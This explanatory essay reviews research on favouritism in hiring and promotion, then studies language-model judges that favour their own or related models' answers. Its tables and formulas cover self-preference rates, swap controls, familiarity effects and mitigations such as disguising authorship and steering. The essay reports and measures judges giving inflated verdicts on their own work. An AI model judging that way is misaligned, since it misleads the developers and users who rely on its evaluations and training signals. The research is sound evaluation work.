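A government that abolishes patronage needs another way to choose people, and examinations may not predict who will be good at some kinds of work. In *The dynamics of institutional change*, Brufal (2026) studied this problem using records of thousands of people who entered the British civil service between 1864 and 1875. A reform in 1870 required much of the public sector to hire by examination. Patronage declined in the offices covered by the reform but remained an important way of hiring. Offices with more routine work adopted examinations, while others did not, and Brufal attributes this to how well each office thought examinations measured future skill.

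We would expect this if officials valued patronage for the information it gave them. An examination can test whether a clerk copies accurately, but not whether he will be discreet or show good judgement. However, a weak appointment is also harder to detect in jobs that are hard to test for, so an official who wanted to keep hiring friends could have defended the practice most easily in these offices. Comparing the later performance of people hired in each way could help distinguish between the two motives.

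### Supporters in Brazil and local officials in India

Politicians today also use public jobs to reward people who helped them win. Voth and Xu report that Colonnelli, Prem and Teso found that newly elected mayors in Brazil hire less qualified supporters. This study compares people's qualifications when they were hired, whereas the naval study compares how people performed afterwards. The mayors might have accepted less education in return for qualities they knew about personally, just as the academies might have accepted weaker publication records. But a mayor may value a supporter's loyalty or past campaigning more than their ability to do the job.

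Brollo, Forquesato and Gozzi found that parties that narrowly win elections in Brazil hire more of their own members, but that the members they hire are on average no less qualified than members of the opposition. The two results may be compatible, because members of rival parties are a different comparison group from everyone who might have applied, and a party can fill posts with its own people without choosing the least qualified of them.

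*Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance*, by Xu, Bertrand and Burgess, compares Indian civil servants whom a rule assigned to their home states with those it assigned elsewhere. Those who served at home were seen as more corrupt and less able to resist improper political pressure. But they were more likely to be promoted late in their careers, because new chief ministers, who head the state governments, favoured officers from their own home districts.

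Chief ministers might have known that some of these officers were better than their reputations. People may also suspect local officials of corruption simply because those officials have friends and relatives nearby. But if the reputations were accurate, a politician might prefer these officers because they gave way under pressure. The politician would then be applying a lower standard of public service, even if he or she felt no affection for the officers and judged them accurately.

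### A disadvantage in China's Politburo

Ties to people in power can also reduce a candidate's chances of promotion. In *Social Ties and the Selection of China's Political Elite*, Fisman, Shi and colleagues (2020) studied who rose from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which has about 200 members, to its Politburo of about 25. The Central Committee formally elects the Politburo, but most experts believe that the existing Politburo decides who joins. Committee members who shared a hometown with a sitting Politburo member were 5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, which halved their chances. Those who had attended the same college as a Politburo member were 9 points less likely to be chosen.

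Earlier researchers had found that ties to Politburo members helped officials win promotion. Fisman and colleagues reproduced this in their own data when they used similar methods, but the result changed when they compared people from the same city or college with one another. Many Politburo members, for example, studied at Tsinghua University, China's most prestigious university. If its graduates are unusually able, they will often win promotion and often have a fellow graduate in the Politburo, even if the tie does nothing for them. Comparing Tsinghua graduates only with one another avoids mistaking the effect of their ability for an effect of the tie.

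Fisman and colleagues suggest that the penalty comes from rivalry within factions. A leader whose power rests on being the most senior figure from a city may not want a second one to emerge. In support, they found that ties to junior Politburo members, who have more to fear from a newcomer, accounted for most of the penalty.

The penalty was equally large when the Politburo member was about to retire. Fisman and colleagues use this as evidence against an informal quota for each city or college, because a retirement would free up the place. It is also harder to explain by rivalry, since someone who is leaving has less reason to fear a competitor, though retiring members might still want to protect a favourite who is staying. The leadership may also have wanted to avoid the appearance of factions, which would fit with the penalty being largest under Mao Zedong, who often denounced factions.

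Comparing people from the same hometown also creates a statistical problem. Suppose many towns each have one candidate in each of ten contests, a lottery picks the winners, and each winner sits on the next selection committee. A town's win gives its next candidate a tie to the committee, but that candidate is no more likely to win than anyone else. Because each contest with a tie follows a win, that earlier win raises the average for the town's other contests. Comparing contests within towns would therefore make a tie seem to lower a candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points on average, although it had no effect. With two candidates per town in each contest, the false penalty would be about 5 points.

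The real selection is more complicated than this lottery, and the size of the distortion depends on how many candidates each city supplied and how long its members stayed in office. But the false penalty can be as large as the one Fisman and colleagues report, and it would not depend on whether the Politburo member was about to retire. The evidence that ties hurt a candidate's chances is therefore weaker than the evidence that earlier studies overstated how much ties help.

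## Language models judging their own answers

Developers and researchers often use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to assess answers from other language models. A *model judge* typically reads a question and two answers, without being told which model wrote each, and picks the better one. Benchmarks rank models by how often a judge picks their answers. Developers also train new models by rewarding answers that a judge scores highly. In self-correction, a model writes a draft, assesses it and revises it. Human experts could do this work, but much more slowly and at greater cost.

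*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another's. It could inflate the judge's benchmark scores, make models trained on its judgments imitate it, and leave mistakes in place during self-correction. But a judge that often chooses its own answers may write better ones. Choosing its own answer when it is better is *legitimate self-preference*, and choosing it when it is worse is *harmful self-preference*. How often a judge chooses its own answers is not enough to distinguish the two, just as a high success rate among an evaluator's friends is not enough to show bias.

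Models differ from human evaluators in two ways. A model normally has no memory of writing the answer it judges, so it has no soft information about it beyond the text. It also uses the same abilities to write the answer and to judge it. An admiral can judge captains well even if his nephew is a bad one, but a model that cannot solve a problem will probably also struggle to tell whether its solution is right.

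Models are easier to study than people because researchers can show the same answer to many judges and, on some tasks, check every answer, including those a judge rejected.

### Summaries with no right answer

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) is an early study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with unlabelled ones by the other models and people. All three tended to prefer their own.

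Panickssery and colleagues also asked each model which summaries it had written, and GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes self-preference, but acknowledged that the correlation does not prove it.

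News summaries have no right answer, so human opinion served as the check on whether the models' preferences were deserved. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries much more strongly than people did. This suggests bias but does not establish it, because if GPT-4's summaries were slightly better for most articles, a very accurate judge would choose nearly all of them, while people who disagreed with one another might choose them only 57% of the time.

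### Problems with a right answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this difficulty by using tasks with answers they could check. They used 500 mathematics problems from MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions from MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+, where they could run the code to see if it worked.

The researchers tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, and could declare a tie. Because the order of the answers can affect a verdict, each judge assessed every pair in both orders, and contradictory choices counted as a tie. To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference,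 the researchers looked at problems where exactly one of the two answers was right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a formula for how the two kinds combine. Suppose a judge must always choose between its own answer and a rival's. Let Acc be how often its own answer is better, *L* how often it chooses its own answer when that answer is better, and *H* how often it does so when that answer is worse. A perfect judge would choose its own answer with frequency Acc. The net bias is the difference between the actual frequency and this one:

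bias = (1 − Acc) × *H* − Acc × (1 − *L*).

The first term is the undeserved credit that the judge's own answers receive, and the second is the credit they deserve but don't receive.

If Acc is 0.7, *L* is 0.9 and *H* is 0.5, the judge picks its own answer in 78% of all cases, correctly in 63% and wrongly in 15%. It also wrongly rejects its own answer in 7% of cases, so its net bias is 8 percentage points. The net bias can be small even when the judge makes many mistakes. If *L* were 0.8, the net bias would be only 1 point, but the judge would be wrong in 29% of cases instead of 22%.

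### How much self-preference was earned

The table shows results for four of the judges. "Earned" is the share of a judge's choices of its own answer that were correct. "Harmful" is how often the judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, which corresponds to *H*.

| Judge | Earned: maths | Earned: facts | Earned: code | Harmful: maths | Harmful: facts | Harmful: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
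| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 33% | 53% | 33% | 30% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 81% | 69% | 87% | 64% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 89% | 81% | 34% | 73% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 84% | 85% | 86% | 73% | 63% |

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and Chen and colleagues conclude that most of this was legitimate. But the earned share depends heavily on how often the judge's answers are right (Acc). The earned share is 81% (63 out of 78) in the example above, but it rises to 97% if Acc rises to 0.95 and the judge gets no better at telling good answers from bad.

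Their finding that better problem-solvers are also better judges has the same weakness. Across the 11 models, accuracy in answering correlated with accuracy in judging at 0.71 to 0.90, depending on the task. But a judge that always chose its own answer would also score well if its answers were usually right.

The harmful rate avoids this problem because it covers only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. It tended to be higher in stronger models, especially in mathematics and on factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception in mathematics, choosing its own wrong answers about as rarely as a much smaller model. Yang, Hu and colleagues later tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they also found that greater capability does not reduce the bias and can make it worse.

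The 86% figure for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics is less reliable than it looks. Strong models make few mistakes, so when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had only 20 problems on which to test this model's harmful self-preference. The figure is also an average that weights each rival equally. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the rivals, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

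The same pattern appears on the factual questions. Qwen2.5-72B always chose its own wrong answer over a right one from Llama-3.2-1B, but only 21% of the time over a right one from GPT-4o. On a multiple-choice test, a very weak model will sometimes pick the right option by luck and explain it badly. A judge that prefers a well-argued wrong answer has made a mistake, but perhaps not because the answer is its own. If the judge got the question wrong itself, it might also prefer another model's answer with the same error.

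The treatment of ties may also make stronger models look worse. In the news summary experiment, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 25% for GPT-4. The rule that Chen and colleagues used counts every such reversal as a tie. An erratic judge would therefore rarely be counted as choosing its own answer, right or wrong, and its harmful rate would be low because of its inconsistency rather than its fairness.

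### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, judges gave only a verdict. In a second version, Chen and colleagues asked them to reason step by step first. In a third, they used Qwen and Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table gives the average harmful rate for the five models tested in all three versions.

| Task | Verdict only | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
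|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual questions | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where a judge can find an error by working through the solution. It helps less with factual questions if the model does not know the answer.

The comparison between the first two columns is more reliable because the same models judged the same answers. The long-reasoning models wrote their own answers, so they made different mistakes from the original models. Some of the improvement in the last column may come from their mistakes being easier to spot.

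Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference less consistently when they compared how each judge treated its own wrong answers with how it treated other models' equally wrong answers. By this measure, reasoning seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models and on the factual questions.

### Panels of other models

Much of what people ask chatbots to do has no answer key. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead used a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and treated its majority verdict on each pair of answers as correct. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on general requests, translation from German and questions that invite false answers. They measured a judge's bias by how much more often it chose its own answers than the panel chose them.

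In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would suggest slight self-preference instead, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in just 50.0% of the same pairs.

The method assumes that the panel's members have little bias for or against the judge's answers, or that their biases cancel out. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the members share. Suppose a judge's answers are better half the time, but it chooses them 60% of the time. If the panel favours the same style and chooses them 55% of the time, the measured bias is 5 points instead of 10. Models trained on similar text, or on one another's answers, could easily share such a bias. A judge can also look biased when it is right,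 if it detects a merit in its own answer that the panel misses.

The researchers checked the panel against human opinion on 100 requests, using answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, but the panel and people agreed on only 74% of individual cases, compared with about 54% if their choices had been unrelated. The panel may be good enough to estimate an average bias, but it is a weak guide to which individual choices were harmful.

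*Beyond the Surface* also reports that larger models are less biased, which seems to contradict the finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates. Part of the explanation is that net bias also depends on how often a judge's answers are worse. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B had a net bias of 42 points against Llama-3.1-70B. Using data released with the study, Roytburg and colleagues calculated that this model gave its own inferior answers, on average, a 49.8% chance of being the better ones, which is close to choosing at random. If a judge's answers are better only 10% of the time, choosing at random produces a net bias of 40 points without any favouritism. A strong model can have a much higher *H* and still show little net bias, because its answers are seldom the worse ones.

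### Results for the models of 2026

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones on 620 medical questions that US doctors had asked at work. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight anonymous answers. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. The study of Italian professorships similarly compared connected and unconnected judges of the same candidate.

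The average places in the table follow from the study's published win rates and rankings. First place is best.

| Model | Place from its own model | Average place from the other seven | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
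| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. These gaps are hard to compare between models because no answer can rank above first. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers first almost every time, but the other judges put them second on average, so its self-preference could not have been much larger than 0.97 places.

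GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, out of 5, than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of the competition. It presumably gives everyone low scores. Comparing only raw scores would have suggested that Terra was biased against itself.

Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so the reference is again a panel of models. But some of the self-preference must be error, whatever the doctors decide. The average place among eight ranked answers is 4.5, and the models gave their own answers an average place of 3.4, which is about 1.1 places too high. Poor judgement could produce some of this, since a weak model that ranked answers at random would place its own too high. But the two Qwen models, whose answers came last, account for little of the total.

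In a second test, the models interviewed a simulated patient, and each then ranked all eight interviews. Self-preference was about half as large, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no general self-preference when models judged sets of story ingredients instead of their own prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose sets of 20 ingredients from the same list of 200, then scored all the sets without being told which model had chosen them. Seven scored their own sets higher on average than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly.

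After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of almost exactly zero when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, and 0.18 points when they included them. An analysis of all ten judges that let self-preference vary by judge showed no significant average effect, though the judges differed considerably. The contrast with the medical study may mean that familiar wording matters. However, telling judges that a set was "your own selection" instead of another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true.

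Other recent studies found no clear self-preference, but their tests were limited:

- *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's verdicts on how models used software tools with automatic checks. On average, GPT-5.4 overrated its own work by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was within the range for the other models it judged. The study could not rule out a bias on one of its measures, where GPT-5.4 overrated itself by 0.17.
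- *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judge explanations of how parts of a neural network work. Neither consistently favoured its own family, but with only two judges it is hard to separate favouritism from differences in strictness.
- *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120b did not favour its own summaries compared with three other judges. The judges often disagreed by more than 10 percentage points, so the study could have missed a smaller bias.

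Human preferences provide a check on panels of models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more often a judge preferred a model's answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges. This removes any preference for those answers that model judges generally share. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points. GPT-5 favoured GPT-4o-mini's answers by 5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by about 8, so the bias can extend to related models.

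If judges also favour models from their own family, the self-preference figures for the medical questions are probably too low, because each model's seven outside judges included one from its own family. This matters in practice because the two OpenAI models showed the most self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' study, and OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical benchmarks, according to a review the study cites.

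One recommendation is to use judges from several model families. This reduces the effect of self-preference but does not remove it, and the models that favour themselves most still gain most. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers came fourth when all eight judges ranked every answer, but dropped to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, when each judge's ranking of its own answers was left out.

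## Why language models favour their own answers

When a model judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one, it may be rating that answer higher because it wrote it. It may instead favour familiar text whoever wrote it, since its own answers contain the wording most familiar to it. Or it may be unable to tell which answer is right, since it has already failed to solve the problem.

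The remedy for a judge that favours its own answers depends on the cause. Hiding authorship should help if the judge favours itself, and rewording the answers might help if it favours familiar text, but neither will help if it cannot do the mathematics. The harmful rates that Chen, Wei and colleagues measured mix all three causes, because they come entirely from questions the judge had got wrong.

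### Swapping in another model's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues devised a control for inability. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong and a rival's was right, and recorded how likely the judge was to choose its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong answer to the same question, kept the rival's answer, and asked the judge again. The second comparison contains nothing by the judge, so self-preference cannot explain its mistakes there. Only the extra preference for its own answer counts as bias:

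excess = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer).

If a judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and another model's 45% of the time, the excess is 5 points. A judge that guessed would also pick its own wrong answer 50% of the time, so that figure alone does not show self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose choices were close to random, had an excess of −0.2 points.

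The researchers reran the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 pairs of answers. Measured self-preference fell by 89.6% on average, and half of the results lost statistical significance. That average includes falls of more than 100%, which occurred when the judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own. Much more of the bias remained in the largest judges. The third column of the table was calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

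| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Chose another model's worse answer | Excess, in points | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, facts | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, facts | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, facts | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | 10.3 | 45 |
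| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The samples for the larger judges are small. The 20-point excess for Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics could be about 10 points too high or too low, judging by its significance level. Llama-3.3-70B had a large excess on factual questions but none in mathematics, which is odd if the cause is a general tendency to favour its own answers.

### How equal are two wrong answers?

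The control depends on the two wrong answers being equally bad, but the matching guarantees only that both are worse than the rival's. For GPT-4's summaries, the stand-ins were newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which may have written better summaries than GPT-4 did. If so, an impartial judge would choose the stand-ins' summaries more often than GPT-4's, so the result of −22.8 points does not show that GPT-4 was free of bias.

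Large judges may have the opposite problem. Many of their stand-ins are weaker models, whose wrong answers are probably less convincing, so an impartial judge could seem to favour itself. A judge may also choose its own wrong option because it repeats the mistake that led to it, which gives no advantage to a stand-in that chose a different wrong option.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for these problems by first using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and then only the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The table shows the excess in points, averaged over mathematics, facts and code.

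| Judge | All stand-ins | Same wrong answer | Closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | −5.4 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.4 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

They consider the three versions consistent, and none gives evidence that small models favour themselves. For the larger judges, however, the results depend a good deal on the choice of stand-in. Qwen2.5-72B has a positive excess in every version, but the estimates for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B are too small to distinguish from chance when the stand-ins are about as accurate as the judges.

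Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) report a much larger effect in a study of newer models, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked judges whether answers met requirements that a program could verify, such as passing a particular code test, and compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failures and those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 1.8, and the largest Qwen model showed no sign of bias.

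GPT-5's ratio is hard to interpret because it compares failures on different tests. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on code, so it evidently spots most errors. When its own code fails, the cause is probably an error that it tends to miss, since it might otherwise have avoided it. Other models' failures include many errors that GPT-5 would never make and easily notices. Pombal and colleagues say that judges still favour themselves after controlling for difficulty, but GPT-5 can misunderstand one test and not another that is equally difficult. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was only 1.5 and statistically indistinguishable from 1.

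### Reasoning helps less than it seemed

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers much less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this test with their control. The table shows their average results for the five judges they tested both ways.

| Task | Own wrong answer chosen, verdict only | Own wrong answer chosen, with reasoning | Excess, verdict only | Excess, with reasoning |
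|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 38% | 37% | 2 points | 9 points |
| Facts | 56% | 60% | 13 points | 3 points |
| Code | 31% | 29% | 5 points | 2 points |

Reasoning hardly changed how often judges chose their own wrong answers. Its effect on the excess, meaning how much more often judges chose their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, was more mixed than Roytburg and colleagues' summary suggests. On factual questions the excess fell for all five judges, because reasoning made them more likely to accept other models' wrong answers. In mathematics it rose sharply for two of the three Qwen models. The comparison is rough because the tests with and without reasoning used different numbers of cases. Pombal and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

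### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges overrate any text they find predictable, including their own. They measured predictability by *perplexity*. If a model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*).

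A text has a perplexity of 4 if a model gives every word a probability of 1/4, and 20 if it gives every word 1/20. Models write by choosing words to which they give a high probability, so their own answers usually have low perplexity.

The researchers used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the rival's. The disagreements were often about style. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see the objects around the user, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

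Wataoka and colleagues could not get GPT-4's word probabilities, so they tested their explanation on six older open models, such as Vicuna and Koala. Four of them favoured predictable answers more strongly than people did, as did Llama models. The four also treated their own answers much like equally predictable answers from other models, so familiarity alone could account for their self-preference. GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference, but this evidence does not show whether familiarity was the reason.

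A preference for predictable text is sometimes justified. Models learn from a great deal of competent writing, so garbled sentences and false statements tend to be less predictable to them. If a judge has learned a subject well, a correct answer will often be more predictable than a wrong one, so predictability deserves some weight. When two answers say the same thing equally clearly in different words, preferring the more predictable one is only a matter of taste. Predictability becomes misleading when the judge has the facts wrong, because its own mistake is then the predictable answer. It can therefore improve a judge's verdicts overall while causing errors in the cases that count as harmful self-preference.

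Researchers could separate evidence of correctness from taste by measuring how well predictability forecasts correct answers and comparing that with how much weight judges give predictability. Human votes are a less certain standard than correct answers, because people have tastes of their own.

More recent work suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preferences and differences in perplexity. The judge also still preferred answers in English when the two answers were equally predictable. Familiarity also cannot explain why, in the experiment by Chae and colleagues, labelling a list of ingredients as the judge's own selection raised the list's score. That result shows that models can favour what they take to be their own work, but judges do not normally see such labels, so it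 does not show that models usually do this.

### Do models judge their own answers more accurately?

The evidence suggests that language models are worse at finding flaws in their own reasoning than in reasoning from other sources, even though they might find their own easier to follow. NIH reviewers, by contrast, judged work from their own field more accurately than other work.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models mark answers as correct or incorrect on nine sets of problems with known solutions. They measured a judge's usefulness as the percentage of accepted answers that were right minus the percentage of all answers that were right. For example, if 60% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, then 73% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the judge accepted only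 20% of the wrong ones, the gain would be 27 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated ones. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from unrelated models. Models also accepted more wrong answers from an unrelated model when its solutions resembled their own.

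Models may miss their own mistakes for reasons other than favouritism. Strong models get mainly the hardest questions wrong, so their mistakes are harder to detect than most. Many also check their work as they write, so the mistakes left in their answers are ones the same model has already missed once. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for older families.

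The swap test could help show whether a judge is biased or better informed if researchers also applied it to right answers. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' 45% of the time, and chooses its own right answers 85% of the time and other models' 80% of the time. Favouring its own answers by 5 points whether they are right or wrong would suggest that it holds them to a lower standard. If it instead chose its own right answers more often than other models' and its own wrong answers less often, it would have an information advantage. Li made the same comparison between strong and weak grant applications.

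One experiment suggests that models can find more of their own errors than they normally do. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took a false statement from a model's reasoning and showed it to the model again in identical words, either as its own thought or as coming from elsewhere, such as a message from the user. Models corrected the statement far more often when it seemed to come from outside. The increase ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points and was statistically significant in 10 of 12 tests. However, a model that objected to everything from outside would also correct more errors, so a full test of accuracy would need to count objections to true statements.

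### Judges related to the model they grade

Developers often train a new model, called a student, on answers written by an existing one, and the student may pick up the older model's style. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour their own students. They trained copies of the same model, each on 30,000 answers from one of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then had these three models judge the students.

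The score is the percentage by which a judge's rate of picking its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's 60% of the time, and Gemini picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 10 percentage points higher, so its score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so differences in the students' quality cancel out, as they do when Benson and colleagues compare managers and workers of the same and different race.

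| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The training answers come from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19–22% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant version | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini with students based on Mistral-7B. The score was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect is not universal. Models that judge images as well as text may show a similar effect. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of judges and other models based on Qwen.

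The judges did not seem to recognise their students' answers. When asked to identify them, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their origin. Judges can apparently respond to these traces without identifying the author, which fits familiarity better than favouritism.

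When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the distinctive formatting had almost the same effect. But the score only compares the judges with each other. If GPT-4o's student writes cautious answers and Gemini's writes brief ones, each judge may favour its own student because the judges give different weight to caution and brevity, without either judgement being wrong.

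In a separate test, Li and colleagues used human votes to measure how much GPT-4's errors favoured its students. Paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this bias, but estimating it from a separate set of examples and adjusting the judge's scores accordingly cut it from 17.8 points to 7.3.

This makes impartial judges harder to find. Even if an organisation doesn't let a model judge its own answers, it may use a judge whose answers helped to train that model, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to know.

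### Disguising who wrote an answer

If judges favour answers they recognise as their own, disguising who wrote them should reduce that preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. Another model then replaced two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms.

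This small change made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Mistral-Small, for example, correctly preferred the rival's answer 34% of the time, up from 27%. Lower quality does not seem to explain the result, because human readers found the edited answers as good as the originals, and the edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer.

It is less clear that recognition leads judges to favour their own answers. Across all the harmful cases, judges were more likely to prefer answers they identified as their own. But Mistral-Small recognised its own answers only 8% of the time, and still chose its own wrong answer in 73% of harmful cases. Replacing words with synonyms also reduced recognition by only 1 to 3 points in the four additional judges for which Mahbub and Feng give figures. Changing the wording affects familiarity too, so the experiment cannot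 easily separate the effect of familiarity from that of recognition.

Mahbub and Feng then disguised authorship more thoroughly by having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the same style. Harmful self-preference increased. The main remaining difference was that only one answer agreed with the judge's choice. Hiding authorship cannot remove this effect, because a judge has to use its own view of which answer is right.

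They also paired the rival's correct option with an explanation by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with the rival's explanation. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option. Style therefore still affected their choices, although a strong model may also have written a more convincing explanation.

The synonyms made judges more likely to reject their own answers, whether right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by up to 5.4%, but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. A judge whose answers are usually right can lose more accuracy by rejecting them more often.

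### Steering a judge's internal activity

Another approach changes the judge instead of the answers. As a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. In a technique called steering, researchers can compare these numbers when the model gives biased and unbiased verdicts, and use the difference to push it towards unbiased ones.

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, steered Llama-3.1-8B as it compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three other models decided which summaries were better. Three of the four versions of steering reversed 97% of the verdicts in which Llama had wrongly chosen its own summary, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of the verdicts in which it had rightly chosen it.

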